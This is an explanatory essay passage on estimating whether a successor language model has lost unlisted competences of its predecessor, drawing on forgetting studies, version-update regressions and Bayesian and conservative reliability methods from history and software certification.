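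There were also large losses of competence. After legal training, the Llama models' scores fell by up to 29.4% on multilingual tasks and by 16.6% on keeping track of a conversation, while reading comprehension hardly changed. One 80-billion-parameter Qwen model gained 0.4% on a standard knowledge test and 0.7% on a test of following instructions, but lost 16.4% on multilingual tasks. A laboratory that ran only the first two tests would have found no loss.

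Thede and colleagues found that preference training, which teaches a model to favour the better of two answers, lowered scores by less than 3% on average, compared with 12.66% for instruction tuning under matched conditions. Replacing the legal material with general material gave no consistent benefit. Limiting how much the weights could change reduced the losses, but the models then learned less law.

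These percentages are relative changes in average scores, so they aren't directly comparable with the shares of lost answers. Thede and colleagues also found no consistent advantage for larger models, so size is a weak reason to assume that B has lost little.

### Erased, or harder to call up

A lost item shows only that B failed when asked in a particular way. Harmon and colleagues warn that their measure may count knowledge as lost when the test only failed to elicit it. They found that some models trained on code put their answers inside a program, and that others would not answer with a letter when the options were numbers.

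OpenMath2 lost more than half of all its known answers, including 56% of those in mathematics, the subject it was trained on. This loss is hard to explain unless the model had learned to present its work differently and so no longer answered in the required format.

Changing the answer format can make an apparent loss disappear. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* reports that all 12 of its fine-tuned models did worse on common-sense questions, by 3 percentage points. When the same questions required answers in a fixed format, the loss became a gain of 1.7 points.

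A model can also retain facts in its weights but fail to give them in its answers. In *Can a Language Model Learn Facts Continually in Its Weights?* (2026), a model learned new facts in twenty successive rounds and then failed questions about the earlier ones. For the facts it failed to recall, the original sentence typically kept 69% of the increase in log-probability that training had given it. Of 327 wrong answers about facts for which the model failed every question, 225 contained something from a fact learned later. The model seems to have retrieved the wrong fact more often than it retrieved none.

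Further training can restore abilities that were never erased. After instruction tuning on legal material, the Llama models in *CapTrack* were 13.5% worse than the originals at following instructions. Preference training then reduced the deficit to 1.7%. The 126,000 preference examples may have taught some of the ability again, so the recovery doesn't prove that it had survived. *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic* (2026) describes how old facts collapse, recover and erode while a model learns new ones, and separates a shift common to many facts from drift specific to each. A little retraining could presumably reverse a common shift for many facts at once, but a fact that had drifted by itself might have to be learned again.

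The engineers can't use an ability that they can't get B to show, so *p* should count it as lost, but only if this happens in their kind of work. If B diagnoses a failed run correctly in plain prose, it doesn't matter to the laboratory that B can no longer answer with a single letter. Rates from multiple-choice tests therefore probably overstate *p* for such work. The laboratory can retry each lost item with a different answer format and a few worked examples, and separately record the items that B then answers correctly.

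### Training on another model's outputs

When B is trained on A's answers, it can fail to learn things A rarely does. Suppose one in 10,000 of A's answers uses an unusual way of reading a log, and B is trained on 20,000 answers. Those answers will include two examples of the method on average, but there is a 14% chance that they will include none. A third model trained only on B's answers can't recover what B never learned.

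The best-known demonstration that successor models can lose abilities is *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, which Shumailov and colleagues published in *Nature* in 2024. They trained a series of models, each on text written by the one before. Rare material disappeared first, and later models produced an increasingly narrow range of text. But when they kept a tenth of the original data in each round, the models became only slightly worse. Gerstgrasser and colleagues argued in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024) that the experiment was unrealistic, because developers add generated text to their existing data instead of replacing it. The collapse didn't happen when they let the data accumulate.

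A single round of distillation does much less damage than a long chain of models. If the student is trained on A's probabilities for every possible next word, it gets some information about words that A rarely chooses. Generated text can also protect old abilities. *Forgetting in Language Models* found that when the original pretraining data wasn't available, text written by the model itself worked just as well for replay. But that model already had the abilities in its weights, so replay only had to preserve them, whereas a distilled student has to acquire them.

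Harmon and colleagues tested three reasoning models that DeepSeek had distilled from its much larger R1. They lost between 8% and 17% of the answers they had known before the distillation. Three models descend from the same raw version of Qwen2.5 with 32 billion parameters. Overall, the one distilled from R1 lost slightly less than the instruction-tuned model and slightly more than Qwen's own reasoning model, but it lost the most answers about culture:

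| Training | Share of known answers lost | Culture only |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction tuning | 9% | 19% |
| Distillation from R1 | 8% | 24% |
| Reasoning training by Qwen's own developers | 7% | 20% |

These figures compare each student with an earlier version of itself. If R1 is A and the distilled model is B, the laboratory needs to know which of R1's abilities the student didn't acquire, and the table doesn't show that. The synthetic experiments in *On-Policy Distillation Teaches New Skills but Not New Knowledge* do compare what a student learned with what its teacher knew, and they suggest that students are more likely to miss facts than skills. Small students trained to imitate ChatGPT also learned its style much better than its knowledge. Neither result measures how often distilled reasoning models lose their teachers' abilities.

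### Models trained afresh

A successor trained from scratch can fail where its predecessor succeeded, even if nobody changed anything on purpose. Researchers noticed this in image and text classifiers before chatbots became common. *Backward-Compatible Prediction Updates* (2021) cites work in which two models that differed only in their random starting weights disagreed on many items, with one wrong where the other was right. *Backward Compatibility During Data Updates by Weight Interpolation* (Schumann, Mansimov and colleagues, 2023) reports the same problem in classifiers retrained on updated data. Averaging the old and new weights reduced the problem, but a laboratory can't do this if B has a new architecture.

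Most of the evidence for language models comes from pairs of public releases. *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (Sheng and Lu, 2026) covers five updates within the Qwen, Llama, Mistral and Gemma families, all with models of 7 to 9 billion parameters. In two of them, the new model's internal state differs in size from the old one's, so the new model can't simply be the old model trained further.

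On the programming test HumanEval, the old models solved between 43 and 125 tasks, depending on the update, and the new ones failed 10 to 17 of those, so the share lost in any one update was somewhere between 8% and 40%. On MBPP, another programming test, the old models solved 121 to 296 tasks and the new ones failed 17 to 40 of those, a share somewhere between 6% and 33%. The models answered at temperature zero and their answers were reproducible, so running them again should give the same losses. But one answer per task can't show whether the new model has lost the ability or would still solve the task on some attempts at a higher temperature.

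Sheng and Lu found that successors lost more than just what their predecessors could barely do, especially on harder tasks. The old model's low confidence only partly explained which items were lost, and no other signal they tried predicted losses reliably across all tasks and updates.

Yu, Zuccon and Leelanupab (2026), in *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments*, chose a task that developers are unlikely to train for directly. They gave successive versions of Gemini, GPT, Qwen and Llama the same instructions to rate how well a passage answers a search query, from 0 to 3, and compared the ratings with human ones. Across two sets of queries and two ways of asking, agreement with the humans fell in about a third of the steps from one version to the next, though sometimes by only a fraction of a point.

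Some of the falls were large. With one set of instructions, GPT-4o mini gave the same grade as the human judges 55.8% of the time, and GPT-5 mini only 35.6%, so the newer model must have got wrong at least 36% of the judgements that the older one got right. With the other set of instructions, however, GPT-5 mini did better than GPT-4o mini, at 45.1% against 39.0%. Yu and colleagues found that new versions often applied the criteria too strictly or gave one aspect too much weight, which seems more like a different interpretation of the instructions than a loss of skill.

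Losses also occurred where the overall result improved. Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite was a better judge than version 3.1, but it got 5.7% of cases wrong that the older version had judged correctly. When Yu and colleagues ran the Gemini Flash models three times, overall agreement moved by less than 0.1 points. This stability makes the large falls credible, but individual judgements may still have changed from run to run, so part of the 5.7% could be noise.

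A comparison based on too few scenarios can show a loss that isn't real. An early draft of *Does Capability Transfer to Subjective Behavior -- and Would Our Instruments Tell Us?* (2026) reported that Claude Opus 4.7 had become worse than Opus 4.6 at holding back unwanted advice, but the two models had only four scenarios in common. When the researchers gave both models the same 30 scenarios, Opus 4.7 was better on this and on the other eight qualities they measured.

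### GPT-5.2's writing

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, publicly confirmed one loss. At a meeting with developers in January 2026, somebody asked him about complaints that the writing of GPT-5.2, released in December 2025, was unwieldy and harder to read than GPT-4.5's. According to Search Engine Journal's *Sam Altman Says OpenAI “Screwed Up” GPT-5.2 Writing Quality*, he replied, "I think we just screwed that up," and explained that OpenAI had put most of its effort into reasoning, coding and engineering.

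This is a less clear example of training from scratch. *OpenAI's Answer to Gemini 3* notes that OpenAI disclosed little about how it made the model beyond improvements "including in pretraining". Willison recorded a knowledge cutoff of August 2025, compared with September 2024 for GPT-5 and GPT-5.1. A new training run would explain both facts, but so would further training of an older model on recent text. GPT-4.5 also wasn't the model's immediate predecessor, so the writing may have got worse in an earlier successor.

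Altman called the emphasis on technical work a decision made "for good reason", but deciding to work on coding isn't the same as measuring a decline in writing and accepting it as a trade-off. Anthropic did accept a measured decline when it lowered Claude Code's default amount of reasoning. Altman also said that "sometimes we focus on one thing and neglect another", which suggests that writing got too little attention. Search Engine Journal doesn't report whether anyone at OpenAI had noticed the problem before the release.

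Whether a loss went unnoticed or was accepted as a trade-off makes no difference to *p*, because users lose the ability either way. It does matter for sensitivity, because an unnoticed loss calls for better tests, whereas an accepted one calls for somebody to report what the tests already found. Trade-offs are also easier to anticipate than unnoticed losses. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.2* (2025) promised better spreadsheets, presentations, code and use of tools, and said much less about writing. A customer who depended on the model's writing could have taken that as a reason to test it first.

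A launch claim that an ability has improved doesn't guarantee that it has. OpenAI said that GPT-5.2 was better at understanding long contexts, but the reviewer Mehul Gupta, quoted by Futurism, complained that it forgot earlier details in documents such as contracts. That is one person's experience. Altman's admission is stronger evidence that a loss occurred, but it doesn't show how often successors lose abilities, because people rarely ask a chief executive about a new model's writing when it is as good as the old one's.

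### Choosing a reference class

The laboratory wants a rate for abilities that nobody has listed, but all these rates come from abilities that somebody could list. There are reasonable arguments that the rate for unlisted abilities is higher, and reasonable arguments that it is lower.

The rate of loss may be higher for these abilities because nobody maintains them. Developers watch the popular benchmarks and can repair a drop before release, so published scores show only the losses that remain after repairs. *CapTrack* found a pattern that fits this explanation: the 80-billion-parameter Qwen model kept its standard knowledge scores while its multilingual ability fell sharply. Few developers are likely to check how well a model judges search results either, and new versions often got worse at it. The engineers also depend on A for its unusual strengths, which an unrelated successor is unlikely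 to share.

An unlisted competence may rest on general skill, which successors usually have more of. Diagnosing a failed run, for example, takes careful reading and reasoning about causes. In Harmon and colleagues' data, most training stages added more correct answers in logic and mathematics than they removed, while losses were greater in cultural and general knowledge. Benchmark scores also fall with changes of format that an engineer would hardly notice.

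Both arguments can be right about different parts of the same job. Working out which of two events caused a crash is mostly reasoning, so a better reasoner should do it better. Remembering that figures from a certain kind of machine are slightly too smooth is more like knowing a fact, and B may never have learned it. The laboratory should therefore assume a higher *p* for competences that seem to depend on particular details, especially if B doesn't descend from A.

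These rates also differ from *p* because a lost item is one question and a competence covers many. Suppose B fails 10% of the tasks that A could do, and those tasks divide equally among a hundred competences. B can't have lost more than ten competences completely, and it can't have lost half or more of the tasks in more than 20. The item rate therefore limits how many competences B can have lost, but only for the population of tasks from which the items were drawn.

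The laboratory's own history is probably the best guide. If the laboratory still has the model that A replaced, it can take that model's successful tasks from the logs, sort them into groups and count the groups on which A does worse. If A were clearly worse on two groups out of 40, the estimate would be 5%, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.6% to 17%. The groups would still be limited to those that a person or program could recognise, but they would come from the right kind of work.

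The table gives the ranges that the published evidence supports. The first three rows come from multiple-choice tests and include some ordinary variation between runs. The fourth comes from programming tasks.

| Successor | Share of the predecessor's right answers lost |
|---|---|
| An assistant trained further on little data | 3–12% (five models) |
| An assistant trained further on much data | 2–53% (seven models) |
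| A distilled model, compared with its own earlier version | 8–17% (three models) |
| A new release in the same family, whatever its descent | Between 6% and 40% (five updates) |
| A distilled reasoning model, compared with its teacher | Not measured |
| A model known to have been trained afresh | Not measured |
| Any successor, for unlisted competences | Not measured |

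## Calculating what a null result adds

With rough figures for coverage, sensitivity and the base rate of loss, the laboratory can calculate how much a null result should raise its confidence in B. Historians face much the same problem when a source doesn't mention an event and they have to decide whether the event happened.

### Arguments from silence

The church historian Eusebius listed and quoted many early Christian works that have since disappeared. He wrote about Papias, a second-century bishop, but didn't say that Papias knew the Gospels of Luke and John. In the nineteenth century, Walter Cassels concluded from this that Papias hadn't known them, and that they either didn't exist yet or had no authority.

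Milstead, in *Religion and Arguments from Silence*, assesses this argument with a method that Timothy McGrew published in 2014. McGrew asks how probable a record would be if the event had really happened, and sees this estimate as the weak point of such arguments. He approximates it by multiplying three probabilities:

- that the author would have noticed the event
- that an author who noticed it would have recorded it
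- that the record would have survived and historians would know of it

If each of the three probabilities is 90%, their product is 73%. A historian who thought the event as likely as not, and then found no record of it, should be 79% confident that it didn't happen. If each probability is 67%, the product is only 30% and her confidence should stay below 60%. Cassels's argument relies on the silence of two authors, so Milstead multiplies six probabilities. If each is 60%, the silence raises confidence that the event didn't happen only from 50% to 51%.

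A null result depends on a similar chain. Coverage, *c*, corresponds to noticing the event, and sensitivity, *d*, corresponds to the other two steps.

Stephens (2011), in *A Bayesian Approach to Absent Evidence Reasoning*, sets out when failing to find evidence for a hypothesis counts against it. The evidence must be more likely if the hypothesis is true than if it is false, and the person must have looked for it. She must also not be certain already, and must take into account everything else she knows. Finding no bear tracks in the snow around a cabin is evidence that no bear has visited, but not if a friend who likes to cover up bear tracks is staying there, because the snow would be clean either way. Similarly, if a laboratory's software retries every failed task and records only the final answer, few failures would appear even if B had become much less reliable. Stephens notes that Elliott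 Sober (2009) also used probabilities to study absent evidence, in debates about fossils and about whether the universe is fine-tuned for life.

Stephens concludes that the saying "absence of evidence is not evidence of absence" is false under these conditions. But Altman and Bland, who used it as a title, were right about the undersized trial they criticised. The trial had a 5% chance of a significant result if one treatment was appreciably better, and a test with a 5% threshold has the same chance when the treatments are equal. The null result was therefore no evidence for either possibility.

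Brewer argues in *When Should Absence of Evidence Be Evidence of Absence* that researchers in the sciences of the distant past often appeal to missing evidence even when they had little hope of finding any, and that this is justified because it helps them investigate related assumptions. This is a problem for anyone who thinks missing evidence counts against a hypothesis only when the evidence was highly expected. Stephens requires only that the evidence be more likely if the hypothesis is true, so on his account failing to find unlikely evidence still counts a little against the hypothesis, by an amount that can be calculated.

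### The formula

In this example, there are 1,000 competences like the one in question, and successors lose 30% of them. This base rate, *p*, is assumed. The value of *c* is 39%, the result for 5,000 probes when one in 10,000 exercises the competence, and *d* is 80%, the estimate from the planted losses.

B has kept 700 of the competences and lost 300. The probes reach 117 of the lost ones, and the reviewers report about 94 of those, which leaves 206 losses unreported. A competence that nobody has reported as lost is therefore one of 906, of which B has kept 700. The laboratory should be 77% confident that B still has such a competence, up from 70% before the comparison.

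In general, a preserved competence produces silence with probability 1, and a lost one produces it with probability 1 − *c* × *d*. The total probability of silence is (1 − *p*) + *p*(1 − *c* × *d*), which simplifies to 1 − *p* × *c* × *d*. Dividing the preserved share by this total gives

P(preserved given silence) = (1 − *p*) / (1 − *p* × *c* × *d*)

Veterinary epidemiologists use a formula of this form to decide how confident they can be that a herd is free of a disease after a sample of its animals tests negative. In place of *c* × *d*, they use the probability that the survey would have found at least one infected animal if the disease was present, which depends on how far they assume it would have spread. If it had infected 2% of a large herd, and the test detects 90% of infected animals, then testing 150 randomly chosen animals gives a 93% chance of at least one positive result. The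 survey is less able to rule out a disease that has infected only one or two animals, much as a comparison is less able to rule out a slight loss. Confidence also falls over time because the disease may enter the herd after the survey, just as a loss may occur in each new successor the laboratory produces.

The table shows how the laboratory's answer depends on the three quantities.

| Base rate of loss, *p* | Coverage, *c* | Sensitivity, *d* | Confidence before | Confidence after a null result |
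|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 39% | 80% | 70% | 77% |
| 30% | 39% | 100% | 70% | 79% |
| 30% | 95% | 80% | 70% | 91% |
| 30% | 95% | 56% | 70% | 83% |
| 5% | 39% | 80% | 95% | 97% |

A flawless method on the same 5,000 probes adds only two points, because most losses are in areas the probes don't cover. Using six times as many probes adds 14 points. But the 80% estimate for *d* came from only 20 planted losses, and its confidence interval extends down to 56%. If *d* is 56%, the larger comparison gives 83% instead of 91%. On the other hand, *d* might rise along with *c*, because 30,000 probes would include about three relevant ones, which gives the reviewers more chances to notice a loss.

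The last row has the highest confidence, but the comparison contributed almost nothing to it. A developer who says "we compared the models and are 97% confident" would be giving the correct figure but misleadingly implying that the comparison produced it. The laboratory should report its confidence before and after the comparison, so that readers can see how much comes from *p*.

The formula assumes that reviewers never report a preserved competence as lost. If they do so 10% of the time, silence is slightly less likely when B has kept the competence, and the 77% falls to 75%. If they were equally likely to report a loss whether or not B had kept the competence, silence would leave the laboratory's estimate at its initial 70%.

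### Repeating the comparison

A laboratory that wants more than 77% confidence might run the comparison ten times on the same 5,000 probes. If it finds no loss each time, it might apply the formula ten times, using each answer as the starting point for the next, and its confidence would appear to reach 99%.

This is a mistake, because probes that missed the competence on the first run will miss it on every run. Repetition can raise *d*, for example by catching a skill that B now shows only occasionally, but it can't raise *c*. Even if ten runs brought *d* to 100%, the laboratory's confidence would reach only 79%.

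Ten fresh sets of 5,000 probes would raise coverage above 99%. If the reviewers' mistakes were independent from one set to the next, the laboratory could then be 99% confident. If these reviewers never recognise some losses, so that *d* stays at 80%, it could be only 92% confident. Changing the reviewers as well as the probes would help to close this gap.

Treating related tests as independent is also a danger in software certification. *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) examines a nuclear power plant's safety system that has passed all its tests. Software failures can come in clusters with long gaps between them, so the model includes the probability that one failure is followed by another.

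A program that fails on 10% of demands has a 0.5% chance of passing 50 tests in a row if its failures are independent. In Salako and Zhao's model, that chance rises to about 5% if half of all failures are immediately followed by another, and to 52% if nine in ten are. Passing 50 tests in a row is therefore strong evidence against a 10% failure rate when failures are independent, but weak evidence when they are that heavily clustered. The laboratory would have this problem if it took 50 consecutive tasks from A's logs, since tasks from the same week often involve the same machines and data. Drawing tasks at random from the whole year makes them less alike.

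### Many competences at once

The calculation so far covers one competence, but the laboratory usually wants to know whether B can do everything A could. Suppose the job depends on 50 unlisted competences, and after the comparison each still has a 2% chance of having been lost. If the losses are independent, the chance that B has lost at least one is 1 − 0.98⁵⁰, or about 64%.

To be 95% confident that none of the competences has been lost, the laboratory would have to be about 99.9% confident about each one. Even with a base rate of 5%, *c* × *d* would have to be 98%. Hardly any comparison could achieve this for competences that nobody has named.

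But losses may not be independent. If B always keeps or loses all 50 competences together, the chance that anything is missing is only 2%. The average number of lost competences is one in both cases, but in the dependent case that's because a few successors lose all 50 and the rest lose none.

The truth is probably somewhere between these two cases. Suppose one training run in ten goes badly, and each competence then has a 15.5% chance of being lost, while in the other nine runs each has a 0.5% chance. The average chance of loss is still 2%, but the chance that B has lost at least one of the 50 competences falls from 64% to 30%.

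When losses cluster, testing some competences also gives evidence about the others. Suppose the laboratory can check 20 of the 50 competences thoroughly, and finds that B has kept them all. If losses are independent, the laboratory learns nothing about the other 30, and there is still a 45% chance that at least one of them is lost. If losses cluster as in the example, 20 clean results make it very unlikely that the training run went badly, and the chance of a loss among the other 30 falls from 22% to 14%.

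It doesn't fall further because the good runs also cause occasional losses, and those remain independent. The laboratory can use its own older models to estimate how much losses cluster. It can rely more on its existing tests if most of those models lost either nothing or a great deal, but not if each lost one or two unrelated things.

### Numbers that nobody knows

One objection to this arithmetic is that if nobody can name the competence, nobody knows what share of probes exercises it, how visible its loss would be or how often successors lose it. The 30%, 39% and 80% would then be guesses, and the 77% would be less precise than it looks.

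Historians have made the same objection. Milstead quotes John Lange, who argued in 1966 that a historical event may be the only one of its type, so it may be impossible to establish how probable a report of it was. Lange thought historians "must continue to rely on their hunches". Milstead accepts this but replies that they can still try the highest and lowest probabilities anyone could reasonably defend and see whether the argument still holds.

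The laboratory's planted losses give a confidence interval for *d* of 56% to 94%. The share of probes that need the competence could be between one in 40,000 and one in 2,000, so *c* for 5,000 probes could be between 12% and 92%. The laboratory could take a range for *p* of 6% to 40% from the five updates that Sheng and Lu studied, though those were losses of single programming tasks. With the least favourable combination of these values, the null result raises confidence that the competence is preserved from 60% to 62%, and with the most favourable, from 94% to 99%.

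A range from 62% to 99% is too wide to support a firm conclusion, but most of that width comes from *p*, which doesn't depend on the comparison. The comparison's contribution is easier to see in odds. The odds of loss are *p*/(1 − *p*), and a null result multiplies them by 1 − *c* × *d*. In the example, it reduces the odds of loss by at least 7% and at most 86%. A laboratory can publish those two figures so that readers can apply them to their own estimates of the base rate.

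If the laboratory can estimate how likely different values are, it can also average them. For example, there might be a 50% chance that the competence shows only in long conversations, which none of the probes include, and a 50% chance that coverage is 95%. The average coverage is then 47.5%, and with *d* at 80% and *p* at 30%, a null result gives 79% confidence that the competence is preserved. This method is correct for one comparison, but applying the average separately to each of many comparisons would again wrongly suggest near certainty. No number of short probes can raise confidence above 82%, because they might all miss the competence.

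### Assuming only what can be defended

Engineers who certify safety software have developed a stricter way to deal with unknown probabilities, called conservative Bayesian inference. An ordinary Bayesian analysis starts with a complete prior distribution, which assigns a probability to every possible failure rate, but hardly anyone can justify that much detail. In the conservative version, the assessor states only the few beliefs she can support, considers every prior distribution consistent with them, and reports the most pessimistic result after updating each one on the test results.

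Suppose A fails 10% of tasks of some kind, and the laboratory is 70% sure that B fails no more than that but has no further view about B's failure rate. Before any tests, the worst case is a 70% chance that B fails exactly 10% of the tasks and a 30% chance that it fails all of them, which gives an expected failure rate of 37%.

B now passes 20 independent tasks in a row. A model that always fails couldn't have done that, so the worst case changes. It now assigns the 30% probability to a failure rate of about 15%, which is worse than A's but low enough that B could plausibly pass all 20 tasks. The expected failure rate falls to 10.6%. More successes would bring it closer to 10% but never below, because the laboratory made no claim about how likely B was to be better than that.

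In *On Reliability Assessment When a Software-based System Is Replaced*, Littlewood, Salako and colleagues (2020) apply this method to a case very close to the laboratory's. They also call the old system A and the new one B. A has a long record, B has passed some tests, and the assessor has some confidence that B is no worse than A.

Regulators already accept informal arguments of this kind. The FDA has a simplified route to market for medical devices that are "substantially equivalent" to existing ones, and French railway law requires that a change leave safety at least as good as before. Salako, Strigini and Zhao (2021), in *Conservative Confidence Bounds in Safety, from Generalised Claims of Improvement*, group such claims with "proven in use" arguments. Someone who has relied on A for a year might be tempted to call B "proven in use" as well.

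Suppose an assessor is certain that B is no worse than A. Littlewood and colleagues prove that she is being optimistic if she uses what she knows about A's failure rate as her prior for B and then updates it with B's tests, even though this seems cautious. In one of their examples, A's record suggests a failure rate of about 1,000 per million demands, with some uncertainty either way. The table compares their worst case with the ordinary Bayesian calculation from the same prior.

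| Tests B has passed without failure | Expected failures per million, using A's record as B's prior | Expected failures per million, worst case if B is no worse than A |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 1,000 | 473 | 500 |
| 10,000 | 83 | 138 |
| 100,000 | 9 | 26 |

After 100,000 tests, the worst case is about three times as high, because tests rule out bad systems quickly and mediocre ones slowly. If B's prior is the same as A's, it includes some very high failure rates. Clean tests soon rule those out, which makes the very low rates more probable. But the assessor knows only that B is at least as good as A. If A is bad, B might be mediocre, and a mediocre system can pass many thousands of tests. A prior with more mediocre systems and fewer bad ones therefore gives B a lower expected failure rate before testing but leaves more doubt afterwards.

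The laboratory would make this mistake if it took A's good year as its starting point for B and then added B's clean comparison as further evidence. B's tests are evidence about B, but A's record limits B's failure rate only if B is no worse than A, and the laboratory can't be certain of that. If it is 90% confident instead of certain, the worst case after 100,000 clean tests in the same example rises from 26 to 114 failures per million. The figure stays above 86 however many tests B passes.

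Littlewood and colleagues give reasons why even a careful engineer should have some doubt. A programmer who fixes one bug may introduce another. A new component may be more reliable by its own specification, but that specification may misdescribe what the rest of the system needs. They know of no case of an assessor quantifying such a belief, and they chose the figures in their examples arbitrarily.

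The doubt should be greater for language models. A reactor's emergency system has one function, so "no worse" refers to one failure rate. A model can be better on average and worse at something the engineers depend on, so the laboratory needs a separate estimate, for each competence, of how likely it is that B is no worse. If B is as likely as not to have lost a competence, that estimate is 50%, even if B leads on every benchmark.

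These results are also hard to use directly because they require B to pass every test, which language models rarely do. Salako and Muhammad (2025), in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, extend the method to systems that have failed some tests. They calculate the lowest probability of success on the next several tasks that is consistent with the assessor's beliefs. They warn that a prior that is cautious for one question may not be cautious for another, so the laboratory would have to redo the calculation to find, for example, the probability that B's failure rate is below a given limit.

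Worst cases can be too pessimistic to act on. If the laboratory rejected every successor that might conceivably be worse, it would never replace A and would lose whatever B does better. Littlewood and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest using the worst case to check how much a more optimistic calculation depends on undefended assumptions. That seems the best use here too. If the ordinary formula gives 91% and the worst case is 62%, the laboratory knows that most of its confidence depends on its choice of numbers, and it can look for evidence about the ones that matter most.

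### What to do when the answer is too weak

The laboratory can use the formula to find how much testing it needs to reach a given confidence. To go from 70% to 90%, it needs *c* × *d* to be at least 74%. If *d* is 80%, coverage must be 93%. That takes about 26,000 probes if only one in 10,000 exercises the competence, but about 260 if the laboratory draws its probes from A's logs and one in 100 does. If *d* is only 56%, even complete coverage raises confidence to no more than 84%, and the laboratory would do better to spend its money on more expert reviewers or on repeated attempts at each task.

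Replaying more old tasks won't help assess work that depends on what the model does next, because a replayed session contains A's questions. The laboratory can avoid this problem by running both models side by side on new work. Each model receives the same failed run, asks its own questions and makes its own diagnosis, and the engineers compare the results without knowing which model produced which. Littlewood and colleagues mention side-by-side running as a situation where assessors should keep updating their beliefs about both systems.

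This takes time when the competence is rare. If the engineers need a competence once in 1,000 tasks, the rule of three implies that it takes about 3,000 tasks to have a 95% chance of seeing a case that needs it. At 50 tasks a day, those tasks take two months. If they need it twice a year on average, the wait is about 18 months, and by then B will probably have a successor. The laboratory also pays for two models throughout, and the engineers can usually follow only one diagnosis, so they may never find out whether the other would have worked.

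For such rare competences, it makes more sense to replace A for ordinary work but keep it available. The engineers can then return to A if they discover a loss, which reduces the harm from being wrong about B, although it doesn't raise the laboratory's confidence in B.

The engineers have to notice the loss first, though, and they may not suspect a wrong diagnosis if it is fluent. They can avoid this problem by asking both models whenever a run is expensive enough to matter, even when B's answer looks right. If the models disagree, somebody investigates before acting. If they agree on a wrong answer, the laboratory is no worse off than it was with A alone. This works even for a competence that nobody has named, because the engineers only have to recognise that a mistake would be costly.

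A's work depended on its instructions, its tools and the software that ran it, as well as its weights. The faults in Claude in 2025 showed that the serving system alone can make a model's answers worse. To keep A available, the laboratory should save all of these parts and occasionally run some of A's old cases to check that they still work together. A customer who rents A from another company can't do this, and needs to know before switching how long that company will keep offering A.

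A's advantage will also shrink as the work changes. Its training didn't cover machines and software that arrived later, so after a year or two the engineers may find that most disagreements come from A being out of date. The records of those disagreements will still be useful, because the engineers can test the next successor on each case in which A was right and B was wrong.
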